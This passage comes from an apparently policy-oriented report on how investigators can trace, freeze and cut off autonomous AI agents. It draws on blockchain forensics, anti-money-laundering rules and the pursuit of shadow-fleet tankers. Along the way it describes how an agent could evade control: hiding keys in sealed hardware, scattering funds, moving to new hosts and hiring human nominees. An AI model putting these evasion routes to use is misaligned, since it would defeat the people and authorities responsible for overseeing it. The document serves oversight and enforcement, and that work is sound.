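| Wallet at a company | The company, if it checked the customer's identity | The company, until the money leaves it |
| Stablecoins under a key the agent holds | Possibly nobody | The issuer, by freezing the address |
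| Bitcoin under a key the agent holds | Possibly nobody | Only someone who has the key or can shut the agent down |

Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, warns that nobody can undo a payment on a blockchain. If an agent pays the wrong address, its owner has to hope that the recipient sends the money back.

Payment protocols such as x402 and AP2 work on top of these arrangements. Sellers who use x402 often rely on a facilitator, a company that checks the agent's signed payment and submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator can refuse a payment, but it may know the payer only as an address. AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, works with cards as well as cryptocurrency. The customer signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy, which gives the seller evidence of the authorisation. An investigator would still need to get the customer's name from the bank or wallet company.

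A third protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, lets an agent open a session with a seller. The agent puts money in escrow, signs a voucher for each purchase and settles at the end. If it makes 4,000 purchases at one cent each, the ledger may show a single payment of $40, and an investigator would need the seller's vouchers to learn what the agent bought and when. Mao and colleagues judged this protocol the most mature of those they examined in early 2026. They found early adopters for x402 but no widely adopted implementation of AP2.

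Nobody has reliable figures on how much agents spend. Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds that data on agents' activity barely exist. Mao and colleagues cite more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform, Virtuals, but the figure is unaudited and comes from people proposing a standard for such payments. Allen and colleagues say that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments generally.

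According to Wu, most of AI agents' activity is on Ethereum and related networks, and they pay mainly in stablecoins, particularly USDC, whose issuer can freeze it. Their savings may be harder to reach. In an experiment Wu describes, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, had 36 language models make monetary decisions in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53 per cent of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79 per cent of the time.

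### Tracing payments on a public ledger

A public ledger shows the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time of every transfer. One person can have thousands of addresses, so an investigator tries to work out which ones belong to the same person, then follows their payments to a firm that has identified its customers.

Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues set out the standard method for grouping bitcoin addresses by owner in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). A bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer must sign for each with its own key, so addresses used together in a payment probably belong to the same person. A second rule links payers to the addresses that receive their change. As with banknotes, a payer may hand over more than the price, and the remainder usually goes to a new address of their own. The researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges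 and shops to find out which groups of addresses belonged to those businesses.

Suppose the agent selling fake concert tickets accepts bitcoin. An investigator might proceed like this:

1. Three buyers have paid 0.010, 0.012 and 0.008 bitcoin to addresses A, B and C.
2. A week later, a single transaction spends all 0.030 bitcoin. It sends 0.0250 to address D and 0.0048 to a new address, E. The remaining 0.0002 is the network's fee.
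3. The investigator infers that one party controls A, B and C, and that E is probably its change.
4. D forwards everything it receives to a large address known to belong to an exchange, so D is probably a deposit address that the exchange assigned to one customer.
5. The investigator serves a subpoena on the exchange, asking whose account received 0.0250 bitcoin through D at that time. The exchange supplies a name, a copy of a passport, a linked bank account and the login records.
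6. E later spends together with address F, which had received 0.4 bitcoin from 40 other addresses. Some of their owners may be further victims.

In 2020 a US federal appeals court accepted a subpoena of this kind to the exchange Coinbase. The court ruled that a Coinbase customer had no constitutional privacy interest in the exchange's records of his transactions or in the public ledger.

The first grouping rule doesn't work on Ethereum, where most agents operate, because an ordinary payment there comes from only one address. Investigators can use exchange deposit addresses instead. If five addresses all send money to the same customer's deposit address, one person probably controls all five. In a 2020 study, Friedhelm Victor could group about 18 per cent of active Ethereum addresses belonging to users, mainly with this rule. The rule depends on the owner using an exchange, so it is little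 help with an agent that never does.

### How tracing goes wrong

Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that their change rule was wrong 13 per cent of the time at first and 0.17 per cent after they refined it. Even the lower rate can cause trouble in a large group of addresses. If a group depends on 1,000 such inferences and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

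One wrong link can group two strangers' addresses together. One version of the rule for linking addresses put the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road into a single group of 1.6 million addresses. An investigator should check each link between the fraud and the suspect, because those links can be wrong even when the average error rate is low.

Commercial tracing software adds many other rules, most of them secret. The US Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) says these tools often draw conclusions from probabilities and don't cover every blockchain. Tracing money from one blockchain to another is likely to reduce confidence further. There is also no common standard for recording the evidence, so some financial institutions save screenshots. Some compare results from several tools, but tools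 that share a mistaken rule will give the same wrong answer.

US courts have accepted cryptocurrency tracing evidence without published error rates. Roman Sterlingov, charged with running the service Bitcoin Fog, objected that the tracing company Chainalysis could not give a scientific error rate for its software. The judge admitted the evidence in February 2024, partly because other evidence supported the software's results, and a jury convicted Sterlingov the following month.

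Tracing is also harder when a wallet contains both honest and stolen money, as an agent's might. Suppose an agent receives $6,000 from fraud victims, then $4,000 for honest work, and sends $5,000 to an exchange. If the first money in is the first out, the whole $5,000 came from the victims. If each payment contains the same mixture as the wallet, $3,000 did. If the last money in is the first out, only $1,000 did. The tokens are interchangeable, so the ledger can't show whose money was sent, and the amount traced to the victims depends on the rule a court applies.

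The expert must also apply the chosen rule consistently. In 2024 an English judge rejected a claim by Fabrizio D'Aloia, a fraud victim, against the Thai exchange Bitkub. The judge accepted that stablecoins are property that a victim can trace, but D'Aloia's expert had not shown that his coins reached the wallet at Bitkub.

### The exchanges' duty to identify customers

Tracing a payment identifies a person only if some firm has checked that person's identity. Since 2019, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has applied its "Travel Rule" to cryptocurrency firms. The sending firm must collect details of the payer and recipient and pass them to the receiving firm. An investigator who serves a legal demand on one exchange can then learn who was on the other side of the payment without serving the other exchange.

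FATF (2026) reports that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed laws to implement the rule, up from 85 of 117 in 2025. But 55 of the 91 had not yet issued findings or taken action against a firm over it, so only about a third of the jurisdictions surveyed had both passed such laws and acted on them. Howcroft (2026) reports that assessors rated 51 of 149 jurisdictions "largely compliant" with FATF's cryptocurrency standards as a whole. An owner can choose an exchange in any of the others, much as the researchers who posed as customers needed only one careless company formation agent.

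The rule also fits agents poorly. In the United States it generally applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, but an agent buying data may pay a few cents at a time. The EU sets no minimum for transfers between cryptocurrency firms, but even there, a payment between two agents that hold their own keys involves no firm that must identify anyone. In the FATF survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated such direct payments considered them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected data on them.

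Allen and colleagues explain that, since 2013, guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime unit has treated exchangers of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not users, who merely spend or hold it. The operator of an agent that buys server time with its own earnings would presumably count as a user. The distinction is sensible for ordinary people, but it means an agent could trade for years without anyone having to ask who owned it.

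The name on an exchange account may also belong to the wrong person. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* lists what an investigator should establish: who controlled the wallet or its signing key, who configured the agent, who benefited, and whether the deployment was negligent, reckless or intentional. TRM sells tracing software and has an interest in making tracing sound essential, but the list is good. The name on the account is mainly evidence of who benefited. Someone else may have written the agent's instructions, and a third person may have rented the server where the key was stored.

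Federal agents and prosecutors also warn that tracing or disrupting ordinary crime takes much more information than a blockchain contains, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets*. For an AI agent, the server records and transcripts described earlier would supply much of that information.

### Freezing the money

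An exchange can freeze a customer's balance as soon as it receives a lawful order. A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens that no custodian holds by adding their address to a list in the token's software. The tokens stay at the address, but the holder of the key can no longer move them. This helps when an agent's operator is hidden or gone, because the investigator needs only the address. Even a profitable agent can't pay for its model or server if it can't spend its money.

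FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) identifies similar points of control in financial services that run as software on a blockchain. Stablecoins make up about 90 per cent of the assets in these services, so their issuers are the most important points of control. Some services also have administrators whose special keys let them pause the software or freeze part of its funds. FATF advises police to identify these people in advance so that they can act together quickly during a theft.

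The US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, will require the issuers it regulates to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. Some issuers already do this. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. An order must describe the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity". TRM Labs warns that an agent could spread money over dozens of addresses before a person noticed anything unusual. An order that lists ten addresses may therefore be out of date when the issuer receives it. Courts will probably have to decide whether an order can also cover addresses that receive the money later.

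Firms can act faster than courts, but they risk a lawsuit if they freeze an innocent customer's money. The US Treasury has asked Congress to consider a "hold law" that would protect firms that voluntarily hold suspicious assets during a short investigation. The protection should depend on a strict time limit and a quick way to object, because an honest business that runs on an agent could otherwise lose its suppliers over a false match.

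Freezing also encourages criminals to change currencies. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that authorities found had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. A stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million, less than 1 per cent of that total, in a wallet linked to the group. The group then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. But an agent that must pay ordinary cloud companies can't easily switch to a coin that they refuse.

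A freeze is temporary, so the authorities need another procedure to take the money permanently. In US civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself and must show that the property was more likely than not connected with a crime. The government notifies anyone known to have an interest in the property and publishes a notice for everyone else. A person who wants the money back must give their name and explain their interest under penalty of perjury.

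This suits agents well because the court doesn't have to decide whether software can be a defendant, as it might if a claimant sued an agent with no owner or members. A hidden operator has to give up either the money or their anonymity. If the operator has died, the heirs can make a claim, and if nobody does, the government can ask for the property by default and return it to the victims. The procedure is harsher on an inattentive owner who never sees the notice, so the government should also send the notice to any address or chat window the agent uses.

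### One large recovery and one large loss

In 2016 a hacker stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $72 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. In February 2022 the US government announced that it had recovered more than 94,000 of them, or about 79 per cent, by then worth $3.6 billion.

The hacker, Ilya Lichtenstein, had sent some of the money through online drug markets and through mixers, which pool many users' money to obscure who paid whom. Investigators followed part of it to exchange accounts, some of them in the real names of Lichtenstein and his wife. To move the coins, however, they needed the private keys. They obtained a warrant for Lichtenstein's online storage account and decrypted a file there that contained the keys.

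North Korean hackers took about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks* reports that 3.8 per cent, or about $55 million, had been recovered by that summer. Investigators knew within days who was responsible and could watch much of the money move. But the thieves moved it quickly, and both they and their keys were beyond the reach of a US warrant.

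Where the keys are kept will often matter as much in a case involving an agent. If the agent's key is in a file on a rented server, a warrant to the host may produce the key along with the transcripts, and the authorities can then move even bitcoin to a wallet they control. They should do this promptly, because a copy of the agent on another server may have the same key. If the key is only inside sealed hardware, as with tee_hee_he, seizing the machine may stop the agent but leave the money where it is.

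### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum. Users deposit fixed amounts and later withdraw them to other addresses, and the ledger doesn't show which deposit funded which withdrawal. In 2020 its developers gave up control of the main programs, so nobody could change them or turn them off.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use its programs. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or stop anyone from using them. It acknowledged that such software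 can do harm, but said it was for Congress to update the law.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The authorities had more success prosecuting the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

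In March 2026 the Treasury told Congress that people may have lawful reasons to use mixers, such as keeping their salary or donations off a public ledger. Live Bitcoin News' *Treasury Backs Crypto Mixer Privacy in 2026 Report* (2026) goes too far in calling this a reversal, since the Treasury's report also describes mixers as a common tool of North Korean hackers and ransomware gangs. In the report, the Treasury also asks Congress to specify which participants in decentralised finance should have duties to prevent money laundering.

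The ruling gives an agent less protection than it may seem to. The Tornado Cash programs run for as long as Ethereum does, whereas an agent needs a host and a model. An agent's money is also separate from its software, so a court could hold that nobody owns the agent and still order an issuer to freeze the stablecoins at its address. The closest parallel to Tornado Cash would be an agent that runs in sealed hardware on a decentralised network and holds bitcoin. The authorities would have the same difficulty with that agent as with Tornado Cash, and would do better to look for the person who launched it and the firms that deal with it.

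### What the authorities have said about agents

Official statements have so far mostly concerned criminals who use AI as a tool. In July 2026 FATF warned that agents could help attackers find flaws in financial software and write code to exploit them. It added that criminals who run downloaded models on private computers can avoid commercial safeguards and automate planning money flows. The thefts it cites, worth over $1 million, involved fake profiles and deepfake job interviews rather than an agent with its own wallet.

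FATF's 2025 *Horizon Scan* went further, describing laundering operations run by agents with minimal human oversight as a potential risk. It warned that "autonomous wallets" could divide money and move it across several countries almost instantly. In its scenario, agents would make small purchases and deposits through many accounts, some opened with false identities. These accounts would be at banks and gambling sites, which have to check their customers, so the scheme's success would depend partly on whether those checks can detect a deepfake.

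The US Treasury discusses AI mainly as a tool for banks and exchanges to detect money laundering. Wu points out that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but are hard to apply to an agent that an anonymous developer runs on decentralised infrastructure.

FATF's approach to decentralised finance suggests how it might treat an agent that exchanges or transfers money for other people. FATF looks for a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service, such as someone who profits from it or can change its settings, and doesn't treat the software itself as a regulated business. An agent's operator would therefore have the same duties as any other exchange, even if supervisors couldn't find the operator. If nobody controlled the agent, it would fall outside the standards, and FATF would rely on regulated firms to check the agent's users before dealing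 with it.

Supervisors have made little progress even with today's decentralised services. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified any in their territory that met FATF's test, and only two had licensed or registered one. A supervisor that can't find the controller of a well-known trading service will have even more trouble finding who controls a small agent that has existed for a week.

### Visible payments without names

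Anyone can see an agent's payments on a public ledger within minutes, and can still see them years later, but if no firm recorded a name, investigators have nobody to compel to identify who is behind them. Bank secrecy gave investigators the opposite problem. Outsiders could not see payments at the Swiss bank UBS or even know that the accounts existed, but the bank had its customers' names. Under legal pressure, it agreed in 2009 to disclose about 4,450 accounts to the US tax authorities.

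How far tracing gets depends largely on whether the operator spends the agent's money. Someone who runs an agent for profit will eventually want to pay rent or buy a car, and will usually have to go through an exchange or a merchant that knows their identity. An operator who has died, or who released the agent as an experiment and wants no income from it, makes no withdrawals to trace.

An AI agent could earn stablecoins from other agents and spend them on computing without the money ever passing through a firm that had checked anyone's identity. The ledger would still show when the agent started, roughly what it earned, which addresses it paid regularly, and which address sent it the first money to pay its fees. Some of the addresses it pays regularly will belong to the companies that keep it running. The first payment deserves particular attention because a new agent has earned nothing,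 so somebody has to fund it, often from an exchange account.

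## Reaching counterparties and infrastructure: lessons from anonymous shipping

An agent may never deal with a firm that asks for its owner's name, but it still has to buy computing, model calls and other services. Investigators can ask the sellers for records, and can ask or order some of them to stop serving the agent. Shipping authorities work in a similar way, because a ship whose owner hides behind companies in several countries still needs fuel, insurance and a port.

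### The parties an agent relies on

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account or wallet that pays, and the text the agent sends | Further calls to the model |
| Host | The customer's payments, the agent's files and connections | Computing |
| Domain registrar | The name and contact details that the buyer of the web address gave | The address, and with it the agent's website and email |
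| Phone company | Who bought the number, where the law requires a check | The number, and so the login codes that other services send to it |
| Freelance platform | The worker's identity, the client's account, their messages | The client's account |
| Hired person | What the job was, where it took place, whom they met | The job |
| Another agent's operator | Requests, payments and perhaps a signed permission | Further business |

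Investigators should first have the host copy the agent's files, then ask all the suppliers to act within the same hour. If an agent has two model suppliers, and one cuts it off on Monday but nobody contacts the host until Friday, the agent has four days to move to another host.

Hu and Fangting expect this kind of control, applied through the services an agent uses, to replace shutdown for agents on decentralised networks. Websites would delist the agent, stablecoin issuers would freeze its money and data services would refuse its requests. Hu and Fangting compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate.

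The people an agent hires are a less obvious source of evidence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent with a card number or login can hire people through Fiverr or Upwork, send them instructions and pay them. Another site, RentAHuman, is designed for agents to hire people and has listed jobs such as taking photographs and attending meetings. In one listing, an agent wanted someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 on 13 February 2026. An investigator who found such a listing would know where to find the user, and the worker could describe the user.

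Physical jobs often lead to a place or a person in this way, but the worker may have seen only one harmless-looking step, such as collecting a parcel. Under the "innocent agent" principle, criminal law generally holds the person who arranged a crime responsible when the one who carried it out didn't know what it was. Krook points out that the principle fails when software made the arrangements, since software can't have criminal intent. He proposes holding both users and workers liable without proof of intent (strict liability) for risks that are common knowledge. Applying this to workers could hinder investigations, because a courier who faces prosecution has a good reason not to talk to the police.

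Platforms also tend to know more about the worker than about the client. EU tax rules, for example, require platforms to collect identity details from people who sell personal services, but not from those who buy them.

### Which suppliers must identify their customers

Banks almost everywhere have to identify their customers, but most of an agent's other suppliers do not. In January 2021 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The rules the department proposed in January 2024 would require cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment source, email, phone number and network addresses, identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

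Even if it had taken full effect, the proposal would have left gaps. It required verification only for foreign customers, so an American operator would have had to show little more than that it was American. It covered services on which customers can run software they choose, which includes hosting providers but probably not a company that only answers API calls to its own model.

Some model providers check identity anyway. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required a government identity document from organisations that want to use certain advanced models through its API. This is a commercial policy that the company can change, and it doesn't bind competitors.

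Identification rules for domain names and phones vary by country. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies that register domain names to verify contact details and to answer lawful requests for them within 72 hours. Germany has required identification for prepaid phone cards since 2017, while Britain and the United States have generally let people buy them anonymously. Because an agent's operator can choose among these countries, an investigator can expect a host's file to contain an email address and a payment method, but seldom a passport.

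A few services don't require customers to identify themselves. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) reports that Venice.ai sells calls to downloadable models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and that the Phala network sells computing in sealed hardware. The paper is speculative design about agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, but these services exist, and Hu and Long conclude that an agent can already buy its own model calls.

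A court can often still reach such a seller, because it is a business with a website. The seller can tell an investigator which address paid and when. It can also block that address, but the agent can create a new one for free. If the agent pays in stablecoins, the issuer could freeze them, which would work better than blocking the address.

### How ships are made answerable

Shipping law gives each vessel several forms of identification, from different sources, so that a lie in one may show up in another.

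The most durable is the number that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, requires on larger merchant ships. It has seven digits, belongs to the hull and stays the same when the name, owner or flag changes. The last digit is a check. Multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, add the results, and the last digit of the total should equal the seventh digit. For the tanker *Soufia 1*, whose number is 9273052,

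63 + 12 + 35 + 12 + 0 + 10 = 132

and the number duly ends in 2. This catches typing errors, but a thief can copy a valid number.

A ship also has a flag state, the country that registers it, inspects it and has almost exclusive authority over it on the high seas. Larger ships must broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil need insurance against spills. When a ship enters a port, local inspectors can check its papers and condition, and can hold it until the owner fixes any serious faults.

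A ship without a nationality has no flag state to protect it. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship that has reasonable grounds to suspect a ship is stateless may board it and check its documents. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) describes such a boarding of the *Soufia 1* on 1 December. Spanish sailors photographed its registration papers, and further enquiries confirmed that it had no valid flag.

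### How the shadow fleet avoids identification

The "shadow fleet" is a loose name for mostly old tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions, chiefly Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) traced one of these tankers, the *Midag*, which used several of the fleet's usual methods.

In May 2026 the ship was called *Midas*, flew Panama's flag and loaded at a Russian oil terminal, where its reported draught (depth in the water) rose from 6 to 14.7 metres. Later that month, the United States sanctioned the ship and its Marshall Islands owner for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had been renamed *Midag* and falsely claimed the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe. A shipping database now names a Liberian company as its owner and lists no liability insurer. The reporters could identify it as the same ship because its hull number had not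 changed.

Other ships steal the numbers of scrapped vessels. The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* reports that the broadcaster NRK found shadow-fleet ships using the identities of at least ten vessels that Norwegian owners had sent for scrap. Shipbreakers in India took apart the *Bow Clipper* in 2025, yet a ship with its identity was passing through the Strait of Hormuz between April and June 2026. NRK also found 17 ships with scrapped vessels' numbers that had gone through 28 port inspections without being detained. These cases show that some inspectors check a ship's papers without checking that the vessel named in them still exists. Because they include only ships that got through, we can't tell from them how often inspectors miss a stolen number.

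Position signals are easy to fake because the ship itself sends them. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) follows the tanker *New Konk*, which stopped transmitting in the East China Sea in April 2023. Ten days later its signal placed it off southern China, but satellite images showed that the ship had never moved.

False ship registration has become a business. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) reports that fraudsters have set up fake registries and forged certificates, and that some countries without an international register have discovered ships claiming their nationality. The IMO listed 529 ships with false flags in April 2026 and 587 in November. Almost 40 member states have reported misuse of their flags.

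Counts of the shadow fleet depend on the definition. *Flags of inconvenience*, from the think tank Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), used a list of 590 shadow vessels that had carried Russian oil between January 2024 and September 2025. It found that 113 ships under false flags carried €4.7 billion worth of Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025. The EU's sanctions list reached 673 ships in July 2026 (Schuler 2026, *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*).

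### What enforcement achieved in 2025 and 2026

The EU began by listing individual ships, which bars them from its ports and from many services, and has gradually moved to the businesses that support them. In July 2026 it extended its rules to vessels that refuel the shadow fleet and, for the first time, sanctioned an agency that supplied crews. On 16 November it listed another 12 people and 101 organisations. Schuler (2026) explains in *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* that these included a Dubai company that the EU says manages tankers through shell companies, a Moscow firm that helped to finance that company, and Balance Insurance, which had insured a sanctioned tanker.

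European states also started to board ships. According to gCaptain, 14 of these states warned on 26 January 2026 that a vessel sailing under several flags or an unclear flag "may be treated as a ship without nationality". The table lists five interceptions.

| Date | Ship | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Boracay* | France | Two months out of service; a court sentenced the captain in absentia to a year in prison |
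| 22 January 2026 | *Grinch* | France | Seized on suspicion of a false flag |
| June 2026 | *Smyrtos* | Britain | Seized for breaking sanctions on Russia |
| 13 November 2026 | *Midag* | EU naval mission in the Mediterranean | False flag confirmed; the ship sailed on |
| 1 December 2026 | *Soufia 1* | EU naval mission in the Arabian Sea | No valid flag; the ship sailed on |

The best measurements concern flags. A later CREA report, summarised in The Maritime Executive's *CREA*, found that authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European or British waters in the first half of 2026, and that the number of shadow vessels with false flags fell from a peak of 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June. *The results and limits of European states' interventions*, from the Polish research institute PISM, also cites CREA data but gives a fall from 138 to 48 in the year to July. The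 starting figures are hard to reconcile, but both series fell by more than half. The IMO's worldwide count rose over part of the same period, so the improvement may be limited to ships in the Russian trade.

Many of these ships moved to another flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register, 93 of them already under sanctions. The *Boracay* returned to service in January 2026 as the Russian-flagged *Phoenix*. PISM notes that others switch to a genuine but less reputable flag, such as Sierra Leone's, before entering European waters. In July, for the first time, every ship that loaded oil at Baltic ports had a valid flag.

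The oil therefore kept moving, on ships with better papers. A rough calculation suggests that detention itself removed little capacity. If all 13 tankers lost two months, as the *Boracay* did, the total would be 26 ship-months. A fleet of 590 ships has 3,540 ship-months in half a year, so the loss would be about 0.7 per cent. The threat of detention had more effect than the detentions, but it mainly changed which flags the ships sailed under.

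*Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that cooperative registers shut ships out just as detentions made false flags riskier, which left Russia with few alternatives to its own flag. CREA found that 72 of the sanctioned ships had changed flags every three to four months before settling on Russia's.

### Legal and political objections

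Article 110 lets a navy board a stateless ship to check its nationality but doesn't by itself authorise the navy to seize the ship for breaking sanctions, which is why the *Midag* and *Soufia 1* went free. US courts have held since the 1980s that any country may apply its laws to a stateless ship, but many lawyers would require a further link, such as a treaty or a crime affecting the country that boards. EU sanctions also don't bind the rest of the world, and states with worse motives could copy the practice of stopping other people's tankers.

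*Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian security institute ICDS, argues that reflagging a ship to Russia removes the most effective legal ground for boarding it. But reflagging also makes Russia legally responsible for the ship, which Russia had used the shadow fleet to avoid. ICDS counts this as progress, though the case of the gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* suggests some caution. The Russian-registered ship exploded in the Mediterranean in March 2026, and Moscow mounted no salvage operation, leaving Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

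Detaining ships also carries a military risk. According to PISM, Russia has threatened to retaliate against countries that detain its merchant ships, and Russian warships and aircraft increasingly escort tankers.

### An agent's number, port and insurer

The shipping system combines several functions, and each has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Function | For a ship | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
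|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Hull number | A key tied to a verified owner |
| Someone who vouches for it | Flag state | A registry that checks owners |
| Its own account of its movements | AIS signal | The operator's logs and the agent's signed requests |
| Independent observation | Satellites | Records of hosts, banks and counterparties |
| Money for victims | Liability insurer | An insurer or a bond |
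| A place it has to visit | Port | Host, model provider or currency exchange |
| Inspection of the unidentified | Right of visit | A power to make a host preserve and examine an agent |

A ship's hull number works as an identifier because replacing a hull costs millions. An agent has no part that is as expensive to replace. A hash of its code changes with every update, and an operator can discard a key and create another for free. An agent's identifier is therefore useful only if the owner loses something valuable by abandoning it, such as a bond or an account with years of good reviews.

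Agents could be harder to impersonate than ships. Anyone can paint a scrapped tanker's number on another hull, but a thief who copies an agent's identifier still lacks the private key needed to sign with it. An owner can still give the same key to a thousand copies of an agent, however. A registry should therefore record when an owner retires a key, and services should check whether a key is in use in more places than its owner declared. The same reasoning applies to ships: if a tanker was scrapped in India, a ship using its number in the Strait of Hormuz must be a different one.

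Insurers could be quite effective, since they can demand logs and spending limits before offering cover, and they lose money if they judge the risk badly. But this works only if they can pay claims. A certificate from an obscure insurer may be worth no more than a flag from a fake registry, so a marketplace that requires insurance needs a list of regulated insurers.

The right of visit is the hardest to apply to AI agents. It exists because the high seas belong to no country and a ship's flag normally keeps other states' navies away. A server is in some country's territory, where no flag protects it and police can already get a warrant. Investigators lack a narrower power, to inspect before there is evidence of a crime. An unidentified tanker is suspicious because the law requires it to have a nationality, but unidentified software is lawful in most places.

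A legislature could create such a power for agents in activities that require identification, such as offering financial services. If an authority reasonably suspected that an agent's stated owner was false, it could order the agent's host to preserve a copy of the agent and disclose the customer's details. Freezing money or stopping the agent would need a separate court order, and the owner could claim compensation if the suspicion proved wrong. The authority would also need to decide beforehand what to do if the stated owner turns out to be false, to avoid repeating the experience with the *Midag*, in which a boarding party confirmed the fraud and then left.

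### Where the comparison fails

A tanker is easier to intercept than an AI agent because it is a single large object that moves slowly. The *Midag* spent over three months off Sri Lanka, visible to anyone with tracking data, and the authorities had days to plan where to meet it. An agent can move to another country within minutes, and stopping one copy does not stop the others.

How easily an agent can move depends on how much data it has to take with it. If it calls an outside provider's model, its keys and memory might come to 10 megabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under a tenth of a second. But every copy still has to go through the model provider, much as ships have to use a port. An agent that carries its own model doesn't need that provider, but it has far more data to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte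 and would take more than two hours to transfer over the same connection. Running it also requires at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per processor, that costs about $19,000 a month, and relatively few hosts could supply them at short notice.

A smaller model can run on one processor in someone's home. If an agent runs there and is paid in bitcoin, there are very few points where authorities could stop it, as they can stop a ship in port. But it would probably be less capable, and it would still need customers or victims, who can preserve what it sent them.

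The EU's list of 673 hulls stays useful when ships change flags, but a list of agents' wallet addresses goes out of date much faster. For agents, it makes more sense to start with the owners, managers, financiers and insurers, which is where the EU ended up in November, because these are people and companies and can't copy themselves.

Shipping also shows that when a registry starts checking ownership, a determined owner can hide behind a nominee. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf, giving it a verified human owner only on paper. Their scenario is fictional, but nominees have done much the same for shell companies for decades.

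### Should services refuse unidentified agents?

If every host, model provider and phone company refused unidentified customers, running an agent would be much harder for hidden operators, but also for many people who have good reasons for privacy or can't prove their identity. A journalist may use an agent to read a company's public filings without revealing an interest in it. Someone leaving a violent partner may want one to look for a flat. A student may want to build something but live in a country whose identity documents the provider's software can't read.

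The burden on honest users depends on how widely services apply the check. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are fraudulent, and an identity check stops 80 per cent of fraudsters but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest customers. Checking everybody stops 80 fraudsters and turns away 1,998 honest customers, or about 25 for each fraudster stopped. If the company instead checks only its 5,000 largest customers, and 60 of the fraudsters are among them, it stops 48 fraudsters and turns away about 99 honest customers, or about two for each fraudster stopped.

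The narrower rule misses more fraud, and operators may split their business into small accounts to stay below the threshold. A company can partly prevent this by treating accounts that share a payment source or start one another's servers as one account. The threshold could also depend on what the customer wants to do. Renting servers automatically, buying phone numbers in bulk and hiring people for physical jobs give an agent more power to spread or cause harm than asking a model a question.

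Verification would burden small developers more than large ones. A large company has staff to handle it, whereas a person with a weekend project may give up after the second rejected document. Small hosts would also struggle. Ship & Bunker reports that fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a ship's registration certificate, and they risk sanctions themselves if they serve a listed vessel. A small host that had to detect forged credentials under a similar threat would probably refuse anyone unusual. A fairer rule would protect a host from penalties if it made a specified check and kept the result.

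Customers who can't or won't show a document could have other options, such as placing their identity in escrow or paying a deposit that covers likely damage. A rejected customer should get a reason, a quick review by a person, and time to retrieve their files.

Refusal would also move some agents to services that do not vet their customers, just as tankers shut out of registers moved first to false flags and then to Russia's. Those services would be less willing to help investigators. But investigators would have fewer services to watch, and the services' suppliers, including the companies that rent them processors and redeem their stablecoins, could ask who their customers were.
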